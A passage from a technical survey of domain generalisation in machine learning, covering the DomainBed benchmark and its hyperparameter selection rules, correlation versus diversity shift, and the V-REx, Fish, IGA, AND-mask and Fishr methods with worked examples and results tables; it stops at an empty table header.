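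The second paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), also by Zheng, studies ERM with a penalty on complex models. It calls a model β-stable if replacing one whole training domain changes its average training loss by at most β. The paper states that the training loss exceeds the expected loss by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2ENε²/β²), and that a stronger complexity penalty makes β smaller.

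This bound fails in a simple case with 16 domains, each containing one example whose loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing one domain changes the average loss by at most 1/16, so β = 1/16. The average has about a 4% chance of exceeding its expected value by at least 0.25, but the bound limits that chance to e⁻⁵¹². The standard inequality for such averages gives an upper limit of exp(−2ε²/(Eβ²)), or about 14%, which is consistent with the true value.

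Both papers add a term for the distance between the training and test distributions. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the faulty steps, and collecting more samples from the same training domains doesn't reduce the term.

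## DomainBed: the methods compared under equal conditions

Until 2020, the evidence for each method came mostly from its inventors' own experiments. The networks, datasets and tuning differed from paper to paper, so a higher score could reflect a better method or just a larger network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote DomainBed, a software testbed, to remove these differences. The first version of their paper, from July 2020, compares nine methods. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2021 compares fourteen, and many of its figures differ from the earlier ones.

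### Seven datasets and 45,900 networks

All seven datasets are image classification tasks:

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Three rates of agreement between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Digits turned by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
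| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at four places | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

Each experiment hides one domain, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the hidden one. Every domain is hidden in turn, which makes 31 tests for each method. A dataset's score is the average over its hidden domains, and a method's overall score is the plain average of its seven dataset scores. PACS therefore counts as much as DomainNet, which has almost 60 times as many images.

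Five of the eight alternatives to ERM appear in the previous sections: DANN, CDANN, CORAL, MMD and IRM. The other three have no invariance penalty. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG trains the model to adapt from some training domains to others.

Each method has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight λ. For every method and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations, with IRM's λ ranging from 0.1 to 100,000. They set aside 20% of each domain's images for choosing among the resulting networks and used the other 80% for training and final testing. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars include the variation caused by choosing hyperparameters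 at random.

Testing nine methods on 31 hidden domains, with 20 hyperparameter combinations and three repetitions of each, takes 16,740 networks. One of the rules for choosing hyperparameters needs extra networks, which brought the total to 45,900. The researchers trained a small network from scratch for the digits. For the other datasets, they started from a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and varied the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes.

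### Three rules for choosing hyperparameters

In ordinary supervised learning, researchers choose hyperparameters using held-out data from the distribution the model will face, but in domain generalisation they have no such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its hyperparameters, and they compare three rules for doing so.

Training-domain validation selects the network with the highest accuracy on images set aside from all the training domains. This assumes that the unseen domain resembles the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite the Ben-David bound, the theory behind DANN. However, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) found in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* that this theory does not tightly explain ERM's performance on new domains.

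Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task by testing networks on domains left out of their training. If the training domains are photographs, art and cartoons, it trains three networks with the same hyperparameters, each on two of the styles, and tests each network on the style left out. The hyperparameters with the best average result are then used to train a final network on all three styles. This method assumes that the training and test domains are drawn from one larger collection of domains. The extra training takes a lot of computation, so Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) did not use this rule in their DomainBed experiments in *SAND-mask*.

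Test-domain validation selects the network with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. It needs no assumption about how the domains are related, but it uses data that should be unavailable in domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods. To limit the advantage, they evaluated each of the 20 networks only once, at the end of training. A larger search can increase the advantage. When they tried 100 combinations for ERM on PACS in the 2021 version, the score under test-domain validation rose from 86.7% to 88.0%, while the score under training-domain validation fell from 85.5% to 85.2%.

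### Results of the 2020 version

The average accuracies over the seven datasets, in per cent, were:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| CDANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
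| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |

With training-domain validation, the best alternative, CORAL, was 0.2 points ahead of ERM. The largest lead under any validation rule was 0.9 points, by MMD with leave-one-domain-out validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat a well-tuned ERM by a significant margin.

Some differences on individual datasets are larger than the differences in the averages. IRM averaged one point below ERM, mostly because of DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. It beat ERM by 0.7 points on both VLCS and Terra Incognita. DANN scored 1.3 points above ERM on VLCS, but 2.1 points below it on Office-Home and 2.8 below it on DomainNet. Rotated MNIST and Coloured MNIST barely affect the ranking under training-domain validation, because all nine methods scored between 97.9% and 98.1% on the first and between 51.5%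 and 52.0% on the second. Including these two datasets in the averages makes the differences on the other five look smaller.

### Why training-domain validation selects the colour shortcut

On Coloured MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% with training-domain validation and 70.2% with test-domain validation. ERM scored 52.0% and 58.5%. The results for each hidden domain show where the difference arises:

| Colour is right in the hidden domain | ERM, training-domain | IRM, training-domain | ERM, leave-one-out | IRM, leave-one-out | ERM, test-domain | IRM, test-domain |
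|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 72.7 | 72.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| 80% of the time | 73.2 | 73.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| 10% of the time | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 65.2 |
| Average | 52.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

(These colour rates come from the result tables and match the original task. The paper's description of the dataset gives a different rate for the second domain.)

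Only the third row reproduces the original problem. In the other two, the training data include the reversed domain, so colour predicts the label correctly only 45% or 50% of the time. Colour is then of little use to ERM, which learns the shape without any penalty term.

When the reversed domain is hidden, the validation images come from the 90% and 80% domains. A network that follows colour classifies 85% of them correctly, and one that follows shape classifies 75% correctly. In the worked example for IRM, the model follows colour at λ = 0 and shape at λ = 100, so training-domain validation selects λ = 0, which turns IRM back into ERM. Colour is as useful for the validation images as for the training images, so validation can detect memorisation of individual training images but not reliance on colour. Using more validation images would make the selection of λ = 0 more certain.

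Ye and colleagues give the same reason for avoiding training-domain validation under correlation shift, where very high training accuracy often goes with low test accuracy.

The random search, which all three selection rules shared, did produce networks that ignored colour. Test-domain validation found IRM networks that averaged 65.2% on the reversed domain, close to the 66.9% in the original IRM experiment, which also used the test domain to choose a model. In DomainBed, choosing the penalty strength this way relied on about 4,700 labelled images from the reversed domain. Shahtalebi and colleagues note that there is also no reliable way to decide when to increase the penalty without a representative test set.

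Leave-one-domain-out validation does no better here, and the worked example suggests why. With two training domains, each trial model trains on only one, where the best ordinary predictor already has an IRM penalty of zero. The trial models therefore follow colour and score 80% and 90% on the held-out domains at every λ, so these scores give no basis for choosing λ.

The rule can favour networks that have learned nothing. Suppose the training domains are the 90% domain and the reversed one. A model that learns colour from either is right only 10% of the time on the other, while a model that gives every image the same label is right 50% of the time. This probably explains why ERM's accuracy in the first two rows fell from about 73% to about 46%. It also accounts for much of the rule's poor overall results, since Coloured MNIST contributes 2.5 of the 3.2 points that ERM's average loses when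 leave-one-domain-out replaces training-domain validation.

MMD seems to have benefited from a similar effect. Its penalty cannot detect the colour shortcut, yet with test-domain validation it scored 50.2% on the reversed domain, against 30.0% for ERM. Guessing would score about 50%, because the two labels are equally common. A strong penalty had probably stopped the network from learning, and guessing is more accurate than relying on colour when its link to the label is reversed. Without Coloured MNIST, MMD's average would be below ERM's under both of the rules where it appears to lead. IRM's average with test-domain validation would drop from slightly above ERM's to 1.8 points below it.

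### What changed in the 2021 version

The published version adds five methods, including V-REx, which penalises differences between the domains' risks. The results in this version come from 58,000 trained networks. With training-domain validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report averages of 66.6% for ERM, 67.5% for CORAL, 66.1% for DANN, 65.4% for IRM and 65.6% for V-REx. CORAL's lead over ERM grew from 0.2 to 0.9 points.

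On Coloured MNIST, switching from training-domain to test-domain validation raises average accuracy from 52.0% to 67.7% for IRM, from 51.8% to 67.0% for V-REx, and from 51.5% to 57.8% for ERM. However, a method can have a higher average on this dataset and still use colour. ARM, which adapts to each batch of test images, averaged 56.2% with training-domain validation because it scored 82.0% on the 90% domain. Shape alone cannot give more than about 75% there, so ARM must have used colour, and it scored only 10.2% on the reversed domain.

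Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state in the published paper that no method improves on ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. But in their own results with leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL averages 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, a difference of 1.8 points. They also report no significant improvement over ERM in a t-test, but a t-test with three repetitions has little power to detect a small improvement.

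Some of the changes between versions are larger than the differences between methods. MMD's average with training-domain validation fell from 66.8% to 63.3%, mainly because its DomainNet score dropped from 39.4% to 23.4%. The lower DomainNet score has a standard error of 9.5 points, which suggests that some runs failed.

CORAL's lead also looks fragile. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran CORAL and ERM on two of the datasets. On Office-Home, CORAL's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2. On Terra Incognita, CORAL had led by 1.5 points in 2021 but trailed by 7.4 in the rerun (41.6% against 49.0%).

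Other researchers can add their own methods to DomainBed, as Ramé and colleagues later did with Fishr. Shahtalebi and colleagues tested two methods that update a weight only when the gradients from different domains agree. With training-domain validation, the two methods averaged 65.5% and 64.6%, both below ERM.

### Why ERM did so well

In the first version, ERM with training-domain validation beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found for four datasets. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, compared with the previous best of 84.5%. They suspected that the improvement came from a larger network, stronger variation of the training images, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, the use of all the digits instead of the usual 1,000.

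By 2021 a newer method, RSC, had a published score of 87.8% on PACS, above ERM's revised 85.5%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC themselves, it scored 85.2%. Differences in tuning and implementation can therefore change a score by as much as the improvements that papers report.

In the 2021 version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also test two of the suspected causes. Replacing the smaller ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, and varying the training images added 0.5. The 3.7 points understate the effect of the larger network, because the average includes two datasets of digits, which use neither network. On the other five, the larger network improved accuracy by about five points, far more than any penalty did. The authors suggest that, for networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet is the main influence on accuracy in new domains.

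If λ can be close to zero, the search includes settings in which a method is practically the same as ERM, which may be why so many methods tie with ERM. But the search has to draw a small λ together with a suitable learning rate. Only about 3 of IRM's 20 random values of λ would be below 1, which may help to explain why IRM does worse than ERM on DomainNet.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that a method's failure to beat ERM can be established only for the datasets, networks and tuning procedures tested, and that a better implementation might still win. They doubt that generalisation is possible in some of these tasks, since it is unclear why a network trained on photographs should recognise cartoons. They also consider most of the datasets unrealistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals or driving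 in different cities as better tests.

The results also cover only images. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) nevertheless describes DomainBed as the widely recognised benchmark for domain generalisation, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (November 2026) still cites DomainBed's finding about ERM. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the tasks may have become too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because their pretraining data included similar images.

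### A benchmark with little correlation shift

IRM and V-REx were built for shortcuts whose relation to the label changes between domains, but most of DomainBed does not test for these. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that outside Coloured MNIST, the domains differ in what the images look like but probably not in how an image relates to its label. *Spawrious* (2023) makes the same distinction, and *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) adds that in benchmarks such as VLCS, domain-specific features do not correlate with the classes.

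Suppose a network learns from photographs, art and cartoons that orange fur indicates a particular animal. If this clue is equally reliable in all three styles, IRM does not penalise it. The network then fails on pencil sketches, where the clue is missing. This failure comes from diversity shift, and a penalty on changes in the relation between features and labels cannot prevent it.

Ye and colleagues measured both kinds of shift and found that diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, while correlation shift dominates in Coloured MNIST. They then compared ERM with 15 other methods on two groups of datasets, using a modified version of DomainBed and the smaller ResNet-18 for everything except the digits. The diversity-shift group contained those three datasets and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The correlation-shift group contained Coloured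 MNIST, a version of the face dataset CelebA, and NICO, which has photographs of animals and vehicles. The accuracies for the methods discussed here were:

| Method | Diversity shift, average | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| V-REx | 70.0 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| MMD | 69.7 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| DANN | 69.6 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 |
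| CORAL | 69.5 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 |

None of the 15 methods was consistently better than ERM in both groups. Ye and colleagues suggest this may be why the methods look no better than ERM overall. The large gains of IRM and V-REx on Coloured MNIST support the objection to DomainBed, but they also depend on how the hyperparameters were chosen. Ye and colleagues used test-domain validation for Coloured MNIST and CelebA, and training-domain validation for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. In the DomainBed results, IRM's advantage on Coloured MNIST disappears when hyperparameters are chosen without test-domain data.

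Even with that help, the gains did not carry over to photographs. IRM was 1.8 points worse than ERM on CelebA and 1.2 points better on NICO, where the standard errors are about two points. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to clinical data and found a similar pattern. The methods improved significantly on ERM only when the shortcut was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it was reversed. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

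The objection also does not explain the weak results of DANN, CORAL and MMD. Feature matching should handle changes in appearance better than any other kind of shift, yet all three methods had a lower average than ERM on Ye and colleagues' diversity-shift datasets.

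## Fishr and its relatives: matching losses and gradients across domains

IRM requires one classifier to be the best possible in every domain. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) introduces V-REx, a penalty based on the simpler requirement that the model have the same risk in every domain. Other methods compare the gradients of the loss. Fish, IGA and AND-mask compare each domain's average gradient, while Fishr compares how much the gradients vary across examples within each domain.

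### V-REx: equal risks in every domain

The V-REx penalty is the variance of the domains' risks:

P(θ) = (1/|E|) Σₑ (Rₑ(θ) − R̄(θ))²

where R̄ is the average of the risks. In the running example, predicting from colour at b = 0.7 has risks of 0.37 and 0.65. The gap is 0.28, so each risk is 0.14 from the average and the penalty is 0.0196. Shape has the same risk in both domains at every b, so its penalty is always zero. This removes the hump that can trap IRMv1 near b = 0.

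For a model that predicts a·shape + c·colour, the gap between the two risks is 0.2c(2 − a). The gap is zero only if c = 0 or a = 2. Since a = 2 gives an average risk of at least 3, a very strong penalty selects the shape predictor. The sign of the prediction follows colour until λ reaches about 16, then follows shape. At λ = 100 the weight on colour is 0.16, compared with 0.27 for IRMv1.

V-REx also selects shape in the two-bit task where IRMv1 keeps colour. The false solution has unequal risks, 0.30 and 0.33, so V-REx penalises it. The predictor that uses only shape has the lowest risk of all the linear predictors with equal risks.

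The gradient of the full objective shows how training equalises the risks:

(1/|E|) Σₑ [1 + 2λ(Rₑ − R̄)] ∇Rₑ

Each domain's gradient has a weight that depends on that domain's risk. For colour at b = 0.7 and λ = 20, the weight is 6.6 for the 80% domain and −4.6 for the 90% domain. Because of the negative weight, training raises the loss in the 90% domain, where the model does best. Krueger and colleagues call this counter-intuitive but sometimes necessary.

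They do this to extrapolate beyond the training domains. Group DRO, which minimises the worst training risk, protects against every mixture of the training domains. Krueger and colleagues extend this to combinations with negative weights that still add up to 1. If the 80% domain has weight 8 and the 90% domain has weight −7, the combined risk for colour is 8(0.65) − 7(0.37) = 2.61, which is its risk in the reversed test domain. The combined risk for shape is still 0.75. This works because the test domain differs from the training domains in the same direction as they differ from each other, only by more. It doesn't work for a shortcut that is equally accurate in all the training domains, because there is no difference to extrapolate.

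One version of the method, MM-REx, minimises the worst such combination directly. Krueger and colleagues found the variance penalty, V-REx, simpler, more stable and more effective. With the settings from the original IRM experiment, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy on the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST, compared with 66.9% for IRM, 66.1% for MM-REx and 22.3% for group DRO.

### When equal risks are the wrong requirement

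Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, requiring equal risk across domains identifies the causes of the label, given at least three different interventions on each input variable. They assume that the data include all the causes, that the domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the label is equally hard to predict from its causes whatever values the inputs take. In *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020), Xie, Ye and colleagues judged the theoretical support for V-REx inadequate and proposed a slightly different penalty with its own analysis.

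V-REx can favour a shortcut when the assumption about difficulty fails. In the earlier causal example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and the noise in Y has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Predicting Y from its cause X₁ therefore has risks of 10 and 20. Predicting that Y equals its effect X₂ has a risk of 1 in both domains, because the noise in X₂ is the same everywhere. V-REx therefore penalises the stable relation but not the shortcut, while IRM accepts X₁. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and in their simulations V-REx did poorly when the amount of noise in the label differed between domains. Hospitals with different rates of diagnostic error would pose the same problem.

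V-REx has an advantage over IRM when the inputs also change between domains. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Coloured MNIST in which the training domains had different shares of the classes, of particular digits or of particular shades of colour. V-REx beat IRM in all three. To check that poor settings were not to blame, they tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. Few settings worked for either method at some of the most severe levels, where IRM never did better than chance and V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three versions.

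### Fish: rewarding gradients that point the same way

Two domains can have equal risks at the current weights and still need opposite changes to those weights. Let Gₑ be the gradient of domain e's risk with respect to all the model's weights. If the inner product G₁·G₂ is positive, a small gradient step on one domain also lowers the risk in the other. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward this agreement. For two domains, they minimise

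R̄(θ) − γ G₁·G₂

and for more domains they average the product over all pairs. Optimising this directly requires second derivatives, so they approximate it with an algorithm called Fish. Fish copies the model, takes one ordinary gradient step on each domain in turn, in random order, and then moves the original weights part of the way towards the copy.

The approximation works because the first step changes the gradient of the second. With learning rate α, a step on domain 1 followed by one on domain 2 moves the copy by

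−α(G₁ + G₂) + α²H₂G₁

plus smaller terms, where H₂ is the Hessian of domain 2's risk, the matrix of its second derivatives. Averaged over the two possible orders, the last term becomes half of α² times the gradient of G₁·G₂. The whole pass is therefore a step on the objective above with γ = α/4. A learning rate of 0.01 corresponds to a γ of only 0.0025, so Fish rewards agreement very weakly. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation gives up direct control over γ, but found that varying the strength in a modified version made little difference.

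In any case, the objective has no minimum when γ is above 0.25, because the inner product for shape alone is 4(b − 0.5)², which is zero at the best value of b and grows as b moves away from it. When Shi and colleagues optimised the objective directly, they normalised the inner product to keep the gradients from exploding.

Shi and colleagues tested Fish on pictures of squares and ovals in which each domain had its own pair of colours, one for each shape. In the test pictures, the colours no longer indicated the shape. With ten training domains, Fish reached 100% accuracy and ERM 50%. When they ran Fish on random groups of images instead of domains, it reached only 50%, so the gain came from the domain labels.

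The gains on ordinary photographs and drawings were smaller. Fish beat the random grouping by 1.6 points on PACS and 2.1 on Office-Home, but not on VLCS. It only matched ERM on PACS. Over the seven DomainBed datasets with training-domain validation, Fish averaged 67.1%, against 67.0% for ERM. Ramé and colleagues list the same scores for Fish beside the revised ERM average of 66.6%, which makes Fish's lead look larger.

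It is also uncertain how well Fish aligns the gradients. Shi and colleagues measured increasing agreement on the coloured shapes. But in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the angles between Fish's updates and the domains' gradients fluctuated considerably on Coloured MNIST and PACS, with no significant improvement over ERM. They attribute this to updating on one domain after another.

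### IGA: penalising differences between average gradients

Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), by Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, penalises the variance of the domains' gradients:

P(θ) = (1/|E|) Σₑ ‖Gₑ − Ḡ‖²

where Ḡ is the average gradient. The method evaluates the risks after one further gradient step, at θ − αḠ. The running example shows why it needs this step. For a·shape + c·colour, the penalty is 0.01c² + 0.01(a − 2)², so it is zero only at a = 2 and c = 0. That model ignores colour, but its predictions are four times too large and its risk is 3. The average gradient at that point is (3, 0), and a step with α = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0), the best shape predictor. Koyama and Yamaguchi work through a similar linear case with the same outcome.

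On Coloured MNIST, IGA reached 62.0% in their experiments, compared with 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. They trained on the full dataset at every step because small batches make the variance estimate too noisy, and they could not train a good model with them. Shi and colleagues object that if a network is already optimal in every training domain, all the gradients are zero and IGA is identical to ERM, even if the network relies on a shortcut.

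### AND-mask: updating only where the signs agree

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, change the update and leave the loss as it is. They compare the signs of the domains' gradients for each weight j and apply the average gradient only if

|Σₑ sign(Gₑ,ⱼ)| ≥ τ|E|

The mask leaves a weight unchanged unless enough domains agree on the sign of its gradient. With five domains and τ = 0.6, at least four must agree. The motivating example is a pair of second-hand chess books, one with arrows printed over the solutions and the other with handwritten answers. A learner could solve both books by using the arrows in one and the handwriting in the other, but only a learner who understands chess could solve a third. An average gradient supports both shortcuts, while the mask is meant to keep only what helps with both books.

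Colour in the running example helps in both training domains, so it is not that kind of shortcut. If both weights start at zero, the gradients for the colour weight are −1.6 and −1.2 in the two domains. The signs agree, so training increases the weight. With small steps and τ = 1, training stops at weights of about 0.30 on shape and 0.51 on colour, where the two domains' gradients have opposite signs for both weights. ERM's weights are 0.29 and 0.60, so the mask reduces the colour weight only a little and the prediction still follows colour.

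Shahtalebi and colleagues use the term "dead zones" for regions where no weight can move. With τ = 1, half of the possible sign patterns block a weight when there are two domains, and 30 of the 32 do when there are five. They found that AND-mask depends on momentum, which carries weights through these regions using gradients from earlier steps. AND-mask is also sensitive to noise, because a tiny gradient with the wrong sign can block an update even when the gradients from all the other domains agree in sign.

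### Fishr: matching the variance of individual gradients

An average gradient hides how much the examples within a domain disagree. Fishr therefore starts from the gradient of each example's loss. If gₑⁱ is the gradient for example i in domain e, and gₑ is the average over that domain's nₑ examples, the variance vector is

vₑ = (1/(nₑ − 1)) Σᵢ (gₑⁱ − gₑ)²

The square applies to each entry separately, so vₑ has one number per weight. With v as the average of these vectors over the domains, the penalty is

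P(θ) = (1/|E|) Σₑ ‖vₑ − v‖²

Ramé and colleagues compare Fishr to CORAL, which matches the covariances of features instead of gradients. Unlike features, gradients depend on the labels.

The running example has two domains and two weights, one on shape and one on colour. Take the colour predictor, with weights (0, 0.7). Its gradient for the colour weight is −0.6 when colour agrees with the label and 3.4 when it does not. In the 90% domain the average is −0.2 and the variance is 4² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.44. In the 80% domain the variance is 4² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 2.56. The same calculation for the other entries gives:

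| Predictor | Domain | Variance, shape weight | Variance, colour weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: (0, 0.7) | 90% | 1.29 | 1.44 | 0.55 |
| | 80% | 2.26 | 2.56 | |
| Shape: (0.5, 0) | 90% | 3.00 | 1.56 | 0.10 |
| | 80% | 3.00 | 2.19 | |

For the colour predictor, the average vector is about (1.77, 2.00). Each domain's vector differs from it by 0.49 in the first component and 0.56 in the second, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.55.

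The shape predictor's penalty is much smaller but not zero. Its average gradient for the colour weight is −1.2 in one domain and −0.9 in the other, because using colour would still reduce the training risk. Subtracting these different averages makes the variances differ. In this squared-error model, an extremely strong penalty would push the weight on shape to 2, as IGA's penalty does.

Leaving out the subtraction solves this problem. Because shape and colour are always +1 or −1, the average squared gradient for each weight is then four times the risk. For the shape predictor, this average is 3 in every domain, so there is no penalty. For the colour predictor, it is 1.48 in one domain and 2.60 in the other, which gives a penalty of 0.63, 32 times its V-REx penalty. Ramé and colleagues found that the two versions of Fishr performed about equally well in their experiments.

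They also derive a more general connection to V-REx. For a classifier with a single output, the gradient for the constant term is the prediction minus the label, so its average square is the mean squared error. The gradient for a feature's weight is the same error multiplied by that feature. If the features are 0 or 1, Fishr therefore compares the domains' errors separately for the examples that have each feature. If a model is too accurate on one group in a domain and not accurate enough on another, the domains' overall risks could still be equal, but Fishr could detect the difference.

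### From gradient variance to curvature

Ramé and colleagues also justify Fishr by the shape of the loss around the final weights. They build on an inconsistency score from Parascandolo and colleagues. Roughly, the score asks how much the risk in domain B could differ from the final risk in domain A if we moved the weights anywhere that keeps A's risk within ε of its final value. If the weights are a minimum in both domains and the Hessians are diagonal, the score for a pair of domains is

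R_B − R_A + ε · maxᵢ (hᵢᴮ / hᵢᴬ)

where hᵢ is the curvature for weight i, and the overall score is the largest over all ordered pairs. If the curvature for some weight is 1 in domain A and 4 in domain B, a change that costs 0.1 in A costs 0.4 in B. Equal risks and equal curvatures make the score small.

Computing curvatures during training is expensive, so Ramé and colleagues replace them with gradient variances through three approximations:

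1. The Fisher information matrix approximates the Hessian. It is the average product of a gradient with itself when the labels are random draws from the model's own predictions.
2. The empirical Fisher matrix, which uses the actual labels, approximates the Fisher matrix.
3. The covariance of the gradients equals the empirical Fisher matrix, up to scale, when the average gradient is zero.

They then keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, the variance vector. They concede that the second approximation is not fully justified in theory and holds only under strong assumptions, in particular that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Keeping only the diagonal is a further simplification, but using the whole covariance matrix of the classifier's gradients gave no better results on Coloured MNIST.

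The second approximation fails for the colour shortcut. Suppose a logistic classifier sees only colour and assigns 85% probability to the label that colour indicates, which is the best single value for the combined training data. The curvature for its weight is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 in both domains, because the Hessian of a logistic classifier does not depend on the labels. The gradient variance is 0.09 in the 90% domain and 0.16 in the 80% domain. Fishr can detect this shortcut because the gradient variance differs between the domains even though the curvature does not.

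Ramé and colleagues support the link with two measurements. In an ERM network trained on Coloured MNIST, the cosine similarity between the gradient variances and the diagonal of the Hessian was above 0.996 in each domain. But cosine similarity ignores size, and in the logistic example the domains differ only in size. The second measurement is stronger evidence: with Fishr, the squared distance between the domains' Hessian diagonals fell from 0.29 to 0.00027, and the squared difference between their risks fell from 0.01 to 0.000004. These figures cover all the network's weights, and the Hessian for the earlier layers does depend on the labels.

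*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) shows that, for the classifier's weights, matching average gradients aligns the errors and their products with the features, while matching Hessians aligns the model's outputs and their products with the features and covariances. In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) nevertheless class Fishr with CORAL as a method that matches only Hessians, which leaves out the label information that distinguishes the two methods on Coloured MNIST. They also prove that matching derivatives limits the loss in a new domain if that domain is a mixture of the training domains. The reversed domain of Coloured MNIST does not meet this condition, because colour agrees with the label 10% of the time there, and no mixture of training domains with 80% and 90% agreement can produce that figure.

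### The training procedure

Storing a separate gradient for every example and every weight of a ResNet-50 takes too much memory, so on DomainBed Ramé and colleagues compute the gradient variances only for the classifier.

1. Draw a batch from every training domain and compute the average risk.
2. Compute each example's gradient with respect to the classifier's weights, and the variance vector of each domain.
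3. Update a moving average for each domain: v̄ₑ ← γv̄ₑ + (1 − γ)vₑ.
4. After the warm-up period, add λ times the penalty, calculated from the moving averages.
5. Update the whole network by gradient descent.

The penalty still trains the featuriser, because the classifier's gradients depend on the features. The warm-up, which is ordinary ERM training, serves the same purpose as the delayed penalty in the original IRM experiment. The hyperparameter search varies the warm-up from none to all of the 5,000 steps, λ from 10 to 10,000 and γ from 0.9 to 0.99. The gradient computation treats the moving averages from earlier steps as constants, and a correction of 1/(1 − γ) keeps the penalty's strength from depending on γ.

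The moving average reduces the noise from small batches. In the running example, V-REx with 32 images per domain gives shape an average penalty of about 0.012, although the true value is zero and the penalty for colour is only 0.0196. When the weights change slowly, a moving average with γ = 0.95 reduces the noise about as much as a batch 39 times as large.

Fishr adds little training time or memory use. With a batch size of 32, it increased training time by 2.7% and memory by 0.2% on PACS. On DomainNet, which has many more classes, the increases were 6.5% and 7.0%. Fish multiplies ERM's training time by roughly the number of domains.

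### Results on Coloured MNIST

Ramé and colleagues used the code and settings of the original IRM experiment and changed only the penalty. They also measured accuracy on greyscale versions of the test images. The averages over ten runs were:

| Method | Training domains | Reversed test domain | Greyscale test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
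| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, classifier only | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, featuriser only | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

The featuriser-only version has the highest test accuracy, but it has not learned to ignore colour. It does worst when colour usually agrees with the label, better without colour and best when colour is reversed, so it must be using colour in the opposite direction. In the greyscale column, which avoids this problem, the three versions of Fishr are almost equal, about four points above IRM and less than two above V-REx. ERM scores highest in that column, so its network had also learned the shapes, but colour overrode them.

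The settings came from a search that had used the test domain to tune IRM, not Fishr. In a version without random label errors, ERM reached 91.8%, IRM 82.2%, and both V-REx and the classifier-only Fishr 95.3%.

### Results on DomainBed

For their main comparison, Ramé and colleagues chose hyperparameters by test-domain validation. The results with training-domain validation are in their appendix.

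| Dataset | ERM, test-domain | Fishr, test-domain | ERM, training-domain | Fishr, training-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
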